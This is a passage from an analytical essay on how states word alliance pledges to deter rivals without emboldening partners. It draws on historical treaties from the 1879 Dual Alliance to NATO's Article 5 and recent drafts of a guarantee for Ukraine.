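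Two treaties that the Eisenhower administration signed in East Asia fit the argument about observability. Benson classes the 1953 treaty with South Korea as conditional and the 1954 treaty with Taiwan as probabilistic. Both partners wanted to overturn the status quo, since Syngman Rhee hoped to reunify Korea and Chiang hoped to retake China. But a demilitarised zone separated the two Koreas, and an army crossing it would have been easy to detect, while there was no such line around Quemoy.

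Benson also tests the predictions on a larger set of alliances, using whether states share a border as a proxy for hidden actions. This is a rough measure. North and South Korea are neighbours, yet in Benson's account the border between them made a conditional pledge practical. A drafter would do better to ask what the guarantor could see along a particular border.

### When a bolder partner helps deterrence

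So far, a bolder partner has been only a drawback. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, by Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, treats boldness as something a guarantor may want to encourage. In its model, a challenger decides whether to threaten a state, which then either gives in or fights. An ally has promised to cover part of the state's costs if it fights. The challenger doesn't know how costly war would be for the state, but it knows the promise makes the state more likely to fight.

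Suppose the partner's whole holding is worth 1 and a rival demands half of it. In a war, the rival would have a 30 per cent chance of winning and taking everything, but would suffer damage worth 0.5 whether it won or lost. It therefore gains 0.5 if the partner gives in and loses 0.2 on average if the partner fights. The damage the partner would suffer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alone, the partner fights only when that damage is below 0.2, so it resists 20 per cent of the time, and the rival gains 0.36 on average from a threat. If an ally promises aid worth 0.6, the partner resists 80 per cent of the time, and the rival loses 0.06 on average from a threat. The rival therefore makes no threat, and the ally never has to provide the aid.

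The result reverses if war does the rival little harm. If its losses from fighting are only 0.2, it gains 0.1 on average even when the partner resists, so no promise of aid will deter the threat. The same aid then raises the chance of war from 20 to 80 per cent. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay call a state "large" if a promise to it can change the challenger's decision and "small" if it can't, regardless of the state's actual size. They find that two large states will promise each other enough aid to deter the challenger completely, while two small states will promise each other none, because aid would only cause wars that leave the pair worse off than giving in.

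When a large state allies with a small one, the large state gains safety and in return promises help that its more exposed ally may really need. The small state doesn't have to act on its promise, because the challenger leaves the large state alone. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay use this to explain the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893. Russia thought that even a nominal alliance would deter Germany from attacking it. France didn't expect an alliance to keep it safe, so it insisted on specific promises of help. Although Russia feared that France might fight Germany over Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken in 1871, it promised 700,000 to 800,000 troops, about half its fighting force.

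These results don't refute the case for guarded pledges, because in this model only the challenger can start a crisis and nobody doubts the ally's promise. The model fits a partner that wants to keep what it has. In the real alliance, Russia worried about Alsace-Lorraine, which is the kind of risk the model leaves out.

Promises of fixed amounts are also hard to reconcile with Benson's view that a guarantor can't credibly limit its help, unless the amount is a minimum. In 1656 Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses, and the French could plan on getting at least that many. But the number in a treaty will do little to restrain a partner that expects its guarantor to send more if the war goes badly.

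Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay's argument also affects the toy model's range. Suppose aid and training help the partner fight better, so that C, the rival's loss when the guarantor joins, doubles from 6 to 12. A p of 0.25 is now enough to deter the rival. But the partner also loses less when it fights alone, and if L falls from 7 to 3, the partner will behave only if p is at most 0.5. The old midpoint of 0.55 is now too high. A guarantor that arms its partner should therefore consider loosening its promise at the same time, although governments often offer weapons and stronger assurances together.

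A stronger alliance can also alarm the rival before it takes effect. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances rarely provoke preventive wars, in which a rival attacks early because it expects to be weaker later. They argue that prospective allies can offer the rival concessions to make up for its coming loss of power. Such bargains are possible only if there are limits on how much power the alliance adds or how quickly. A drafter who chooses a firm pledge may therefore still want to phase in the troops and bases behind it.

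### Keeping two adversaries guessing

A guarantor may have no settled side. In the 2003 book *Pivotal Deterrence*, the political scientist Timothy Crawford studied states that try to stop two adversaries from fighting each other, which he calls pivots. Knopf (2006), in *Book Review by Jeffrey W. Knopf of Pivotal Deterrence*, explains that a pivot can make two threats. If one adversary won't go to war without the pivot's support, the pivot can threaten to stay neutral. If that adversary would fight even if the pivot stayed neutral, the pivot has to threaten to join the other side.

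The pivot has to send each adversary one of these threats without undermining the other. If Austria had been certain in the 1870s that Germany would defend it against Russia, for example, a German warning that Austria might have to fight alone would have been worthless. Crawford concludes that the pivot needs to be ambiguous, so that neither adversary can be sure what would happen if it started a war. He counts as successes Bismarck's efforts to keep Austria and Russia at peace in that decade and American efforts to prevent a war between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus in the 1960s.

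According to a review titled *Pivotal Deterrence* (2004), the strategy works only if the two adversaries fear each other more than they fear the pivot. The pivot must also be at least as powerful as they are, prefer the status quo, and believe that both would go to war if sure of its support. Crawford adds that the strategy is likely to fail if either adversary can find another useful ally. But in Zagare and Kilgour's formal model, a partner's ability to realign can make the guarantor's threat to the rival more believable.

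Crawford includes Britain in 1914 among the failures, but judges Sir Edward Grey more kindly than most historians do. He argues that Grey was trying to act as a pivot, and that his ambiguity somewhat restrained both France and Germany in the last days of the crisis, though not enough to prevent war. France and Russia were already allied, as were Germany and Austria-Hungary, so Britain was far from the only ally available.

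Pivotal deterrence can also backfire by starting what Crawford calls a "blame game". Each adversary tries to manoeuvre the other into escalating, hoping the pivot will blame the other side and refuse to support it. The prospect of being judged at fault is what gives a conditional pledge its strength, but it also gives both sides a reason to create incidents. Knopf finds Crawford's book persuasive but of limited use in an emergency, because the success of pivotal deterrence depends almost entirely on the distribution of power and the allies available, which a leader can't change quickly.

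### When the rival and the partner read the pledge differently

The toy model assumes that the rival and the partner agree on p, the chance of intervention, but the pledge can work even if they don't. With the original numbers, the rival must put p at 0.4 or more and the partner must put it at 0.7 or less. If the rival thinks p is 0.9 and the partner thinks it is 0.1, the pledge will restrain both. Eisenhower aimed for roughly this difference in beliefs in 1954 with his secret notes and public threats.

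Benson doubts that a guarantor can reliably keep the ally's and the adversary's expectations so far apart. Both know that the guarantor wants to deter the adversary and restrain the ally, so each has reason to discount what it hears. Benson therefore asks first whether one public signal would be enough, and treats private messages as reinforcement. This is a sensible rule for drafting, because a pledge that works when everyone has read it will still work after a leak.

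Misreading is dangerous when the rival underestimates p and the partner overestimates it. Suppose the true p is 0.55, in the middle of the range. If the rival thinks it is 0.35 and the partner thinks it is 0.75, the rival will attack and the partner will provoke the rival, although each is wrong by only 0.2. Wishful thinking tends to produce these errors, because a rival that wants to attack hopes the guarantor will stay out, and a partner that wants to press a claim hopes the guarantor will intervene. Defense Priorities warns about the partner's error, citing quasi-allies that wrongly believe they have American protection.

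*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* questions the assumption in some research that challengers adjust their behaviour to an ally's expected reliability but their targets don't. If targets also adjust, the doubts that tempt a challenger to attack may make the target more willing to compromise. A shaky pledge might then lead to more threats but not many more wars.

A conditional pledge can survive more misreading than an ambiguous one. The rival is deterred if it puts its risk at 0.4 or more, and the partner starts to provoke if it puts its chance of help at 0.7 or more. An ambiguous pledge with a p of 0.55 therefore tolerates an error of 0.15 by either side. A conditional pledge with an e of 0.1 puts the rival's risk at 0.9 and a guilty partner's chance of help at 0.1, so it would still work if the rival underestimated its risk by half or the partner thought its chance of help was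 six times what it really is. The guarantor gets this larger margin only if both sides believe that it can tell who started a war and will act on what it finds.

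## Writing the trigger: which attacks count

The drafter of a conditional pledge has to turn the general idea of helping a partner that did not start the war into conditions that a foreign ministry can check, often within hours and with poor information. Governments have mostly done this by naming an attacker, excluding provoked attacks, listing the territory they will defend, or settling in advance who decides whether an attack counts.

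### Naming the attacker

Germany and Austria-Hungary aimed their 1879 alliance at Russia. Under the articles in *Dual Alliance, 7 October 1879*, if Russia attacked either empire, the other had to help with its "whole war strength". If any other country attacked, the ally owed only benevolent neutrality, so Austria-Hungary had no duty to fight France on Germany's behalf. But the full duty also applied if Russia supported the other attacker, either by fighting or by taking military measures that menaced the victim.

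Naming the attacker is probably the easiest condition to check, because it is rarely unclear whose army has crossed a border. It also stops the partner from using the alliance in its quarrels with other states. But it doesn't protect the guarantor from entrapment in the partner's quarrel with the named rival, which is usually the one the guarantor fears. Article 1 of the 1879 Dual Alliance between Germany and Austria-Hungary made no exception for a Russian attack that Austria-Hungary had provoked. In the preamble, which the online archive GHDI reproduces in *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)*, the two emperors promised "never to allow their purely defensive agreement to develop an aggressive tendency". But no article withdrew help from an ally that broke this promise, and in July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary in a war that Austria-Hungary had started against Serbia.

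The treaty was also secret, and a secret trigger can't deter anyone. But under Article 4, if Russian armaments became menacing, the emperors would tell the tsar, at least in confidence, that they would treat an attack on either of them as an attack on both. Wilhelm I told him about the treaty in a private letter within a month. Article 3 may be more useful to a modern drafter. It set a five-year term and required the two governments to discuss, a year before the term ended, whether the reasons for the treaty still held. Such a review might reveal the slow change in a guarantor's interests that Edelstein and Shifrinson describe.

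### Excluding provoked attacks

When Italy joined the two empires in 1882, the three governments added the missing condition that the ally must not have directly provoked the attack. Under Article II of GHDI's *Triple Alliance with Austria and Italy (May 20, 1882)*, Germany and Austria-Hungary had to help Italy with all their forces if France attacked it "without direct provocation on her part". Italy owed Germany the same help if France attacked Germany. Article III extended the duty to all three allies if two or more outside great powers attacked one or two of them, again without direct provocation.

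Article IV covered an ally that struck first because it felt threatened. If an outside great power endangered an ally's security and the ally had to go to war as a result, the others owed it benevolent neutrality and could join in if they wished. Under many later pledges, the partner either qualifies for help or doesn't. A middle step such as benevolent neutrality makes the argument over who started a war matter less, because a partner that fails the main test is still owed something.

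Nobody defined "direct provocation" or chose a judge to decide whether it had occurred. In 1914 the Italian government argued that Austria-Hungary had begun a war of aggression and that Italy therefore had no duty to fight. Italy stayed neutral, negotiated with the other side for months, and entered the war against Austria-Hungary in 1915. The exclusion let Italy stay out of its ally's war but didn't restrain the ally. Italy also wanted Austro-Hungarian territory, so it is hard to know whether the clause affected its decision or only gave it a respectable reason.

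### Drawing the territory

The United States used geography to define which attacks counted in its treaties with South Korea in 1953 and with the Republic of China on Taiwan in 1954. In a State Department (1953) report, Dulles told Eisenhower that the Korean treaty was "firmly dedicated to peace" and would deter aggression. But the drafters had to protect South Korea without promising to defend any territory its president, Syngman Rhee, might conquer in the North.

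Article III of the Korean treaty covered territory under each side's administrative control, plus any territory that one side later recognised as lawfully under the other's control. When the Senate approved the treaty in January 1954, it narrowed this by attaching an understanding that neither side had to help the other except against an external armed attack. The United States would owe Korea help only if the attack fell on territory that Washington had recognised as lawfully under South Korean administration. If Rhee's army had seized a northern province and then faced a counterattack there, the United States would not have had to help. Time reported that the vote was 81 to 6, and that the United States had no obligation to support a South Korean "liberation" of the North or to defend the South against internal subversion.

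But the understanding limits only where an attack comes from and where it lands, not who started the fighting. If a South Korean raid had brought a northern army across the demilitarised zone, that army's attack would have been external and would have fallen on recognised territory. To prevent this, Washington relied on military control, a firmer safeguard than wording. In an agreed minute of November 1954, South Korea left its forces under the operational control of the American-led United Nations Command.

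The negotiations over the Taiwan treaty suggest another reason for tying the trigger to an armed attack on listed places. According to a State Department record of the talks, the Nationalist foreign minister, George Yeh, argued for continuing consultation on the grounds that the Communists were continuously violating China's territorial integrity. If such violations had been the trigger, the Nationalists could have invoked the treaty on the day it took effect.

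### Choosing who judges

In March 1939, after Germany had occupied what remained of the Czech lands, Britain gave Poland a pledge that largely let Poland decide which attacks counted. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, told the House of Commons that Britain would give Poland all the support it could against any action that "clearly threatened Polish independence" and that the Polish government "considered it vital to resist with their national forces". Britain could in principle have disputed whether independence was at stake, but ministers could hardly have done so in public once Polish troops were fighting. The Conservative politician Duff Cooper remarked that Britain had never before let a smaller power decide whether Britain went to war.

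Even this pledge left Britain some discretion. The Times argued the next day that the pledge protected Poland's independence but not every inch of its frontier. The difference mattered because of Danzig, a largely German port outside Polish sovereignty in which Poland had special rights. The formal treaty of August 1939 kept the reliance on Polish judgement, but a secret protocol listed Danzig among the cases covered and named Germany as the attacker. Britain therefore had no treaty duty to fight the Soviet Union when it invaded eastern Poland on 17 September.

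The guarantee is a poor example of emboldening, although it seems to invite it. Poland had rejected Germany's demands over Danzig on 26 March, five days before Chamberlain spoke, so the pledge can't have caused that refusal, though it may have made a later compromise less likely. Germany then invaded without any serious provocation. Britain's declaration of war two days later was at most entanglement, in Kim's terms, not entrapment.

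With Chiang Kai-shek, the United States did the opposite of what Britain had done with Poland. In notes exchanged on 10 December 1954, Dulles and Yeh made the use of force from Nationalist territory "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was "clearly an exercise of the inherent right of self-defense". The U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* (1955) includes the text of the notes. The agreement requirement covered all territory the Nationalists held or might later hold, including Quemoy and any foothold on the mainland.

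The notes made it unnecessary to define provocation, because Washington could refuse permission for a raid instead of arguing afterwards about whether it had caused an attack. The notes set no penalty for raiding without consent, but a government that did so would have broken its own agreement before it asked for help. Chiang also agreed not to move jointly equipped forces away from Taiwan and the Pescadores if this would substantially weaken the islands' defence. This was meant to limit how many American-supplied troops he could put at risk elsewhere, but by 1958 he had about a third of his ground forces on the offshore islands.

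Formally, the veto ran both ways, since American use of force from the same territory also needed agreement. In a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, Dulles pointed to this reciprocity and thought the Nationalists should welcome publicity. Benson describes the notes as secret, but Eisenhower soon sent them to the Senate, on 6 January 1955, and the Senate had them printed. Publication may have helped, because a rival that knows about a veto has less reason to fear that the pledge covers an invasion.

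Some evidence suggests that the veto held. In 1962, when Chiang was preparing to attack a mainland weakened by famine, the Kennedy administration refused its support and told Beijing so through diplomats in Warsaw. Chiang did not invade, but the notes were only part of the reason, because he could not have succeeded without American help.

### The conditions on a guarantee for Ukraine

American drafts from November 2025 for a guarantee to Ukraine combined several of these devices. Axios published the peace plan in *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025) and a companion text on the guarantee in *Trump peace plan for Ukraine includes NATO-style security guarantee* (2025).

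| Event | Draft | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Russia makes a "significant, deliberate, and sustained armed attack" across the armistice line | Companion text | The US president consults allies and decides what measures to take, possibly including force |
| Russia invades Ukraine | 28-point plan | A coordinated military response; sanctions return and Russia loses the benefits of the deal |
| Ukraine invades Russia | 28-point plan | Ukraine loses the guarantee |
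| Ukraine fires a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause" | 28-point plan | The guarantee becomes invalid |
| Either side changes the agreed territorial arrangements by force | 28-point plan | "Any security guarantees" cease to apply |

The last condition appears to contain a drafting error. Russia and Ukraine both undertake not to change the territorial arrangements by force, and the guarantees lapse if there is a breach, but the text does not specify whose. Under a literal reading, Russia could cancel Ukraine's guarantee by invading. The drafters presumably meant a breach by Ukraine, since another point promises a military response to a Russian invasion, but a guarantor that wanted to avoid its commitment could use the literal reading.

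The thresholds are also uneven, because a Russian attack has to be significant, deliberate and sustained to count, while one Ukrainian missile can end the guarantee. Under terms described by Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news outlet, Kyiv would also lose its assurances if it shelled Russian territory unprovoked. If Russia shelled Ukraine, the assurances would remain, but sanctions would not return and there would be no military response. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interprets the guarantee in *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine* as lapsing even after an unintentional Ukrainian attack, which could include a stray missile.

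The companion text provides for a joint mechanism with NATO and Ukraine to assess any claimed breach, and for a monitoring commission led by European states. Under the 28-point plan, a Peace Council headed by President Donald Trump would monitor the whole agreement. Neither draft specifies which of these bodies would decide whether Ukraine had cause to fire a missile. Ukraine would at least take part in the joint assessment, but Russia would not, even though the companion text has a line for Russia's signature.

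These drafts did not become a treaty. In January 2026 European and Canadian leaders met American envoys in Paris over a statement that would include binding guarantees, but Bloomberg's *US to Promise Ukraine Support to Counter New Russian Attacks* (2026) described the text as subject to change and to Washington's approval. In November Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said that Russia was "comfortable" with a guarantee based on Article 5. *Kushner says he believes Russia is ‘comfortable’ with NATO-like security guarantees* (Arhirova, Hatton and Dazio, 2026) reported that it was unclear what form the guarantee would take or whether either side would accept it. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, answered that any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine was unacceptable (DeCamp, 2026, *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine*).

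Kushner also made granting the guarantee conditional on its being unlikely ever to be needed, and it would go to Congress, according to *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026). Zoria added that Kyiv had yet to see any commitment in writing. On 30 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky was still discussing "concrete options" with a senior NATO commander, *Zelensky discusses 'concrete' security guarantees with top NATO commander* (New Vision, 2026) reported the next day. At the start of December 2026, then, the parties had announced no agreed trigger.

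### How provocation clauses fail

A pledge that covers only "unprovoked" attacks leaves open how far back to look for a provocation. If a Russian drone hits a Ukrainian power station and Ukraine replies with a missile at an airbase near Moscow, Kyiv will say that it had cause, and Moscow will point to whatever Ukraine did the week before. Each side can usually find an earlier wrong, so a guarantor can choose the starting point that justifies helping or staying out, whichever it prefers.

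A rival can also stage the provocation. On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border, and Germany used this and similar incidents to justify invading Poland the next morning. That November, the Soviet Union shelled its own village of Mainila, blamed Finland and invaded four days later. Few foreign governments believed either story, but a staged attack only has to be believed long enough to delay the guarantor's decision while the rival advances.

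The earlier toy model gives a rough idea of how often staged incidents can fool the guarantor before a conditional pledge stops deterring the rival. With the original numbers and an e of 0.1, the rival's chance of facing the guarantor was 0.9, well above the 0.4 needed to deter it. If the rival can stage an incident that fools the guarantor half the time, the chance falls to 0.45, which still deters it. If the incident fools the guarantor 60 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 0.36 and the rival attacks.

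The partner can get around the clause by provoking the rival with acts too small to count. Survey ships in disputed waters, raids by irregulars and arrests of fishermen can all draw a violent response without amounting to an attack. Raising the threshold for provocation makes this easier, but lowering it lets the rival treat any scuffle as proof that the partner has lost its protection. The rival can also seize territory one village at a time without triggering the pledge, as long as its attacks stay below "significant, deliberate, and sustained."

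No definition removes these problems, but a drafter can decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. The guarantor can make two mistakes, abandoning an innocent partner or rescuing a guilty one. Requiring the partner to prove its innocence makes the first more likely and the second less likely, and presuming its innocence does the opposite. Under the 1954 notes, force without American consent had to be "clearly" self-defence, which put the burden on the partner. That was the right choice for a partner like Chiang. A guarantor whose rival is good at staging incidents would do better to help unless the partner is clearly guilty. A guarantor can also match the penalty to the breach, for instance by suspending arms deliveries after a minor one, so that the partner does not lose all protection over a single missile.

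### Refusing to honour a pledge

Sometimes the trigger's wording requires help and the guarantor still believes that its partner engineered the attack. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, asks when a state may then refuse. He rejects the view that an ally must always honour a defence duty, since South Korea, for example, should not have to accept near-certain nuclear destruction to make a negligible contribution to an American war with China. He also rejects the view that it may refuse whenever it likes. His own answer, for cases in which the guarantor's survival is not at stake, sets two conditions, and the guarantor must meet both:

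1. It reasonably believes that its partner is highly likely to entrap it, and soon. "Reasonably" means that any state in the same position would reach roughly the same conclusion from the evidence.
2. It has clearly told the partner of its concerns, at the proper diplomatic level and with time for a reply, and the partner has not changed course.

His main example, which sets aside NATO obligations, is an imagined crisis under the 2021 Franco-Greek defence pact. An ultranationalist Greek government wants to take Northern Cyprus and unite Cyprus with Greece. It plans to provoke the Turkish navy into attacking a Greek drillship in disputed waters, then call on France for help. French intelligence learns of the plan. France protests through diplomats and the French president telephones the Greek prime minister, but Greece carries on. Rubin concludes that France may refuse to fight until Greece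 changes its behaviour.

His first reason is that Greece would be exploiting a promise that France made for another purpose, and so would temporarily forfeit its right to French help. His second is that partners are less likely to try this if they know in advance that guarantors will refuse. One objection is that France can't be certain of Greek intentions. He replies that international law and most just war theorists already distinguish a pre-emptive war, against a near-certain and imminent attack, from a preventive one, although both rest on fallible beliefs.

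The argument about deterring partners is more useful to a drafter, and is also a reason to put the rule in the treaty. If the French pact excluded attacks that Greece had secretly provoked, France could stay out without breaking any duty. If the rule is unwritten, the guarantor decides for itself whether the rule applies, and a government that simply didn't want to fight could claim to have feared entrapment.

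The suspension of help is also very broad. Suppose Turkey discovered the quarrel and attacked Greece for reasons of its own before the drillship sailed. Greece would still be under suspicion and would still have ignored the warnings, so France could refuse to help even though nobody had provoked the attack. A narrower rule would withhold help only in a war that the partner had engineered. This would give the rival less opportunity to attack, but France would have to establish what caused the war.

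### How often states keep their pledges

Researchers who count broken promises also have to check what each treaty's trigger covers. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Ned Sabrosky found that allies had fought alongside their partners in only 27 per cent of the cases in which a partner was at war. Many of the allies that stayed out had never promised to fight in that particular war, so the figure makes alliances look less reliable than they were. Under the 1879 treaty, for example, Austria-Hungary would have kept its promise by staying benevolently neutral if France alone had attacked Germany.

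In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) used treaty texts to check whether the fighting in wars between 1816 and 1944 had met each treaty's conditions, and whether the ally had then done what the treaty required. By that standard, allies kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, used the same approach with newer data, extended it to 2003, and found that states kept about 50 per cent of their commitments. Most of the difference from the earlier result comes from the added years. The rate before 1945 was 66 per cent, not very far below the earlier result, but from 1945 to 2003 it was only 22 per cent. Revisions to the data account for the rest of the difference.

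That fall may have happened without governments becoming less honest. As in Beckley's study, the count leaves out attacks that were deterred, and rivals tend to attack partners whose guarantors they expect to stay away. If the strongest pledges after 1945 deterred most attacks, weaker pledges would make up most of the observed cases. The 22 per cent figure should therefore not be read as the chance that a typical modern guarantor would come to its partner's defence.

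Deciding whether an ally broke its pledge also remains difficult. Rubin treats the failure of Russia and four other members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization to help Armenia in its 2020 war with Azerbaijan as a breach, and uses it to test rival views of the duty. Vladimir Putin said at the time that the fighting was not on Armenian territory. Most of it was in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, which other states recognised as part of Azerbaijan, so on Putin's reading it did not trigger the alliance's pledge.

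A high rate of kept promises also gives a partner only limited reassurance, because the more conditions a treaty has, the fewer wars meet them and the more easily the guarantor can stay out without breaking its word. A partner therefore needs to know how many of the attacks it fears would meet the trigger, as well as how often its guarantor has kept its promises.

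## Writing the response: the discretion in NATO's Article 5

The twelve states that founded NATO in 1949 guarded against unwanted wars mostly by giving each member wide discretion over how to help an ally that is attacked. Unlike the Triple Alliance treaty of 1882, their treaty has no exclusion for provoked attacks. But a member that thinks an ally provoked an attack can take this into account when it decides how much help to send.

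### What Article 5 requires

The promise is one long sentence in Article 5 of NATO's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949). It begins with the members' agreement that an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America counts as "an attack against them all". This part is automatic, so no member can treat an attack on Norway as a problem for Norway alone. It also gives every member a legal ground for fighting, because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows states to defend one another against armed attack. But it doesn't put any member at war, and a government first has to conclude that an armed attack has taken place. *The NATO Treaty Does Not Give Congress a Bye* (Glennon, 2022) quotes Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state in 1949, as writing that each party kept the right to decide this for itself.

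After an attack, each member "will assist" the victim and must act "forthwith". It does so "individually and in concert with the other Parties", so each government has its own duty to respond, which doesn't depend on a joint vote. Each member chooses its response, because the treaty requires "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". A government may therefore choose sanctions or arms deliveries instead of force. The action must be meant to restore and maintain the area's security, which is a loose standard. A government that offered only condolences after an invasion would struggle to argue that it had met this standard, though no court could make it do more.

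Because each member decides alone, an attacker is more likely to face at least one of them than if all had to agree first. Suppose, for illustration, that five strong members would each fight with a probability of 0.5 and make up their minds independently. An attacker would then have a 97 per cent chance of facing at least one of them. If all five had to agree first, the chance would be 3 per cent. Real governments watch one another, and Washington above all, so the true difference is smaller. Still, a reluctant member can stay out without releasing the others from their duty, but it can keep NATO's own headquarters and commands out of the fight because the alliance's council works by consensus.

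Article 6 limits Article 5 to attacks on members' territory in Europe and North America, on Turkey, and on islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. It also covers attacks on members' forces, ships and aircraft in or over those places and the Mediterranean. Several founders still had large empires in 1949, and this limit kept most colonial wars out of the treaty. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain had no claim under Article 5. The limit would also exclude an attack on Hawaii.

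The exception was Algeria, which France governed as part of its own territory. The State Department's *Minutes of the Fifteenth Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1949) record the Dutch ambassador, Eelco van Kleffens, remarking that including Algeria had strengthened Italy's case for joining. The area grew again when Greece and Turkey joined. The original text, in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1949), listed occupation forces in Europe and ships and aircraft in the North Atlantic area. A protocol signed in 1951 added Turkish territory and the Mediterranean and covered members' forces more generally. A guarantor that relies on geography to limit its risk therefore has to consider how later members could expand the area.

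Article 11 requires members to carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". For the United States, this preserved Congress's power to declare war. Glennon recounts that senators repeatedly asked whether the treaty obliged the country to react to an attack on Paris or Copenhagen as it would to one on New York. They also asked whether it let the president do anything that would otherwise need congressional approval. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee answered no to both questions in its report.

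### How the wording changed in early 1949

In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty, which promised a member under attack in Europe "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". They wanted a comparably firm promise from the United States. But the American negotiators needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and in June 1948 the Senate had endorsed joining such pacts only "by constitutional process".

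The Rio Treaty of 1947, in which the American republics agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, was a model for the opening of Article 5. Under a separate article of that treaty, no member could be required to use armed force without its consent. The North Atlantic draft of December 1948 had no such article. It required each party to take "forthwith such military or other action" as "may be necessary" to restore security. If military action was in fact necessary, a party was arguably obliged to take it even if that party thought it unnecessary.

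On 3 February 1949 Acheson and his adviser Charles Bohlen went through the draft with two senators whose support they needed. Tom Connally, a Democrat, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Arthur Vandenberg was its leading Republican. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks describes the senators' suggestions as mostly inconsequential, except on Article 5.

When the four men met again two days later, they discussed almost nothing else. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949), Vandenberg wanted to remove "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". He objected that an alternative draft, which followed the UN Charter more closely, left doubt about who would determine what was necessary. Connally said that Senator Walter George agreed with him that any hint of an automatic declaration of war would cause trouble. Connally also thought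 that a country giving so much could insist on safeguards for Congress. Bohlen conceded that the United States was in one sense giving more than it would receive, but replied that the pact would work only as a joint enterprise that every party had entered willingly.

The argument soon became public. On 14 February Connally warned the Senate against letting European nations declare war and leaving Americans to do the fighting, a plain statement of the fear of entrapment. The French ambassador called on Acheson the same day and, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949), complained that official secrecy was embarrassing his government while American journalists were discussing specific wording. The French government also had parliamentary committees to satisfy.

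A New York Times editorial, quoted in the newspaper report *Atlantic Pact With Teeth in It Is Nearing Conclusion*, tried to separate the legal question from the strategic one. It accepted that a treaty was unlikely to take away Congress's power over war. But it argued that nobody should doubt that the United States would resist specified aggression, by military action if necessary, and that this certainty mattered more than "any form of words". Another report from that month, *U.S. Undertakings in Atlantic Pact*, described the State Department and the Senate committee as moving closer together. Acheson had explained that the text could mention military aid without making it automatic.

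The final text shows what each side obtained.

| December 1948 draft | Vandenberg's preference | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| "forthwith" | Remove it | Kept |
| "military or other action" | Remove "military" | "action", with armed force named as one possibility |
| "as may be necessary" | Remove it | "as it deems necessary" |

The Europeans kept the demand for speed and an explicit reference to force, but the senators obtained the most important change, from action that "may be" necessary to action that a member "deems" necessary. Allies could have argued under the earlier wording that a member had misjudged what was necessary, whereas under the final wording they can argue only that its judgement wasn't sincere.

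On the day the text became public, Acheson told Americans that the treaty did not mean the United States "would be automatically at war" if someone attacked an ally. The Senate approved the treaty in July by 82 votes to 13.

### What members did after the 2001 attacks

NATO has invoked Article 5 once, on behalf of the United States. Glennon's account of the weeks after 11 September 2001 shows how much members can still decide even after a televised attack. On the first day the allies condemned "barbaric acts" without calling them an attack under the treaty. On 12 September they declared that Article 5 would apply if the attack proved to have come from abroad. On 2 October, after a briefing on the investigation, they concluded that it had, and they agreed on specific measures two days later.

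The measures were modest. Members shared more intelligence, opened their airspace and ports to American forces, and improved security at American bases. The alliance sent ships to the eastern Mediterranean and seven radar aircraft, with crews from thirteen countries, to patrol American airspace. British forces joined the first strikes on Afghanistan on 7 October, but under American command, because Washington preferred to choose its partners and run the war itself.

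Germany used its discretion openly. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder obtained parliament's approval on 19 September before offering help, and announced that Germany would not join air strikes or send ground combat troops. Glennon regards that choice as entirely Germany's under the treaty. Germany soon changed its position. In November Schröder tied a vote on sending up to 3,900 troops to a vote of confidence in his government, and narrowly won. German special forces later went to Afghanistan.

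NATO's response to the September 11 attacks is weak evidence of how it would treat a small member under invasion. The United States was the strongest ally, it wanted little help at first, and nobody suspected it of provoking the attack to draw the others in. The episode does show that the response can grow or shrink with domestic politics long after the alliance has agreed that Article 5 applies.

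### Firmer and looser promises

Three other pledges show how far the wording of a response can vary.

| Pledge | Trigger | What the guarantor owes | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels Treaty (1948) | Armed attack on a member in Europe | All the military and other aid in its power | Treaty |
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | Armed attack on a member in the treaty area | Such action as it deems necessary | Treaty |
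| Article 42(7) of the EU treaty (in force since 2009) | Armed aggression on a member's territory | "aid and assistance by all the means in their power" | Treaty |
| US order on Qatar (2025) | Armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones "if necessary" | Executive order |

The Brussels wording is the firmest because it commits each member to send all the military aid it can. But in 1948 its members had little to send. The weaker American promise did more to reassure western Europe because American power backed it, so a partner comparing two offers should consider the guarantor's forces before the wording of its pledge.

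The EU clause also sounds firmer than Article 5, but it omits the word "military" and protects the "specific character" of some members' defence policies, which accommodates neutral states such as Ireland and Austria. France invoked it after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, then negotiated with each government over what it would give. Germany sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate to support the campaign against Islamic State, but did not carry out air strikes. Its first reaction in 2001 had been much the same, under the weaker wording of Article 5. In practice, the promise of help by "all the means in their power" seems to have let each government decide what to offer.

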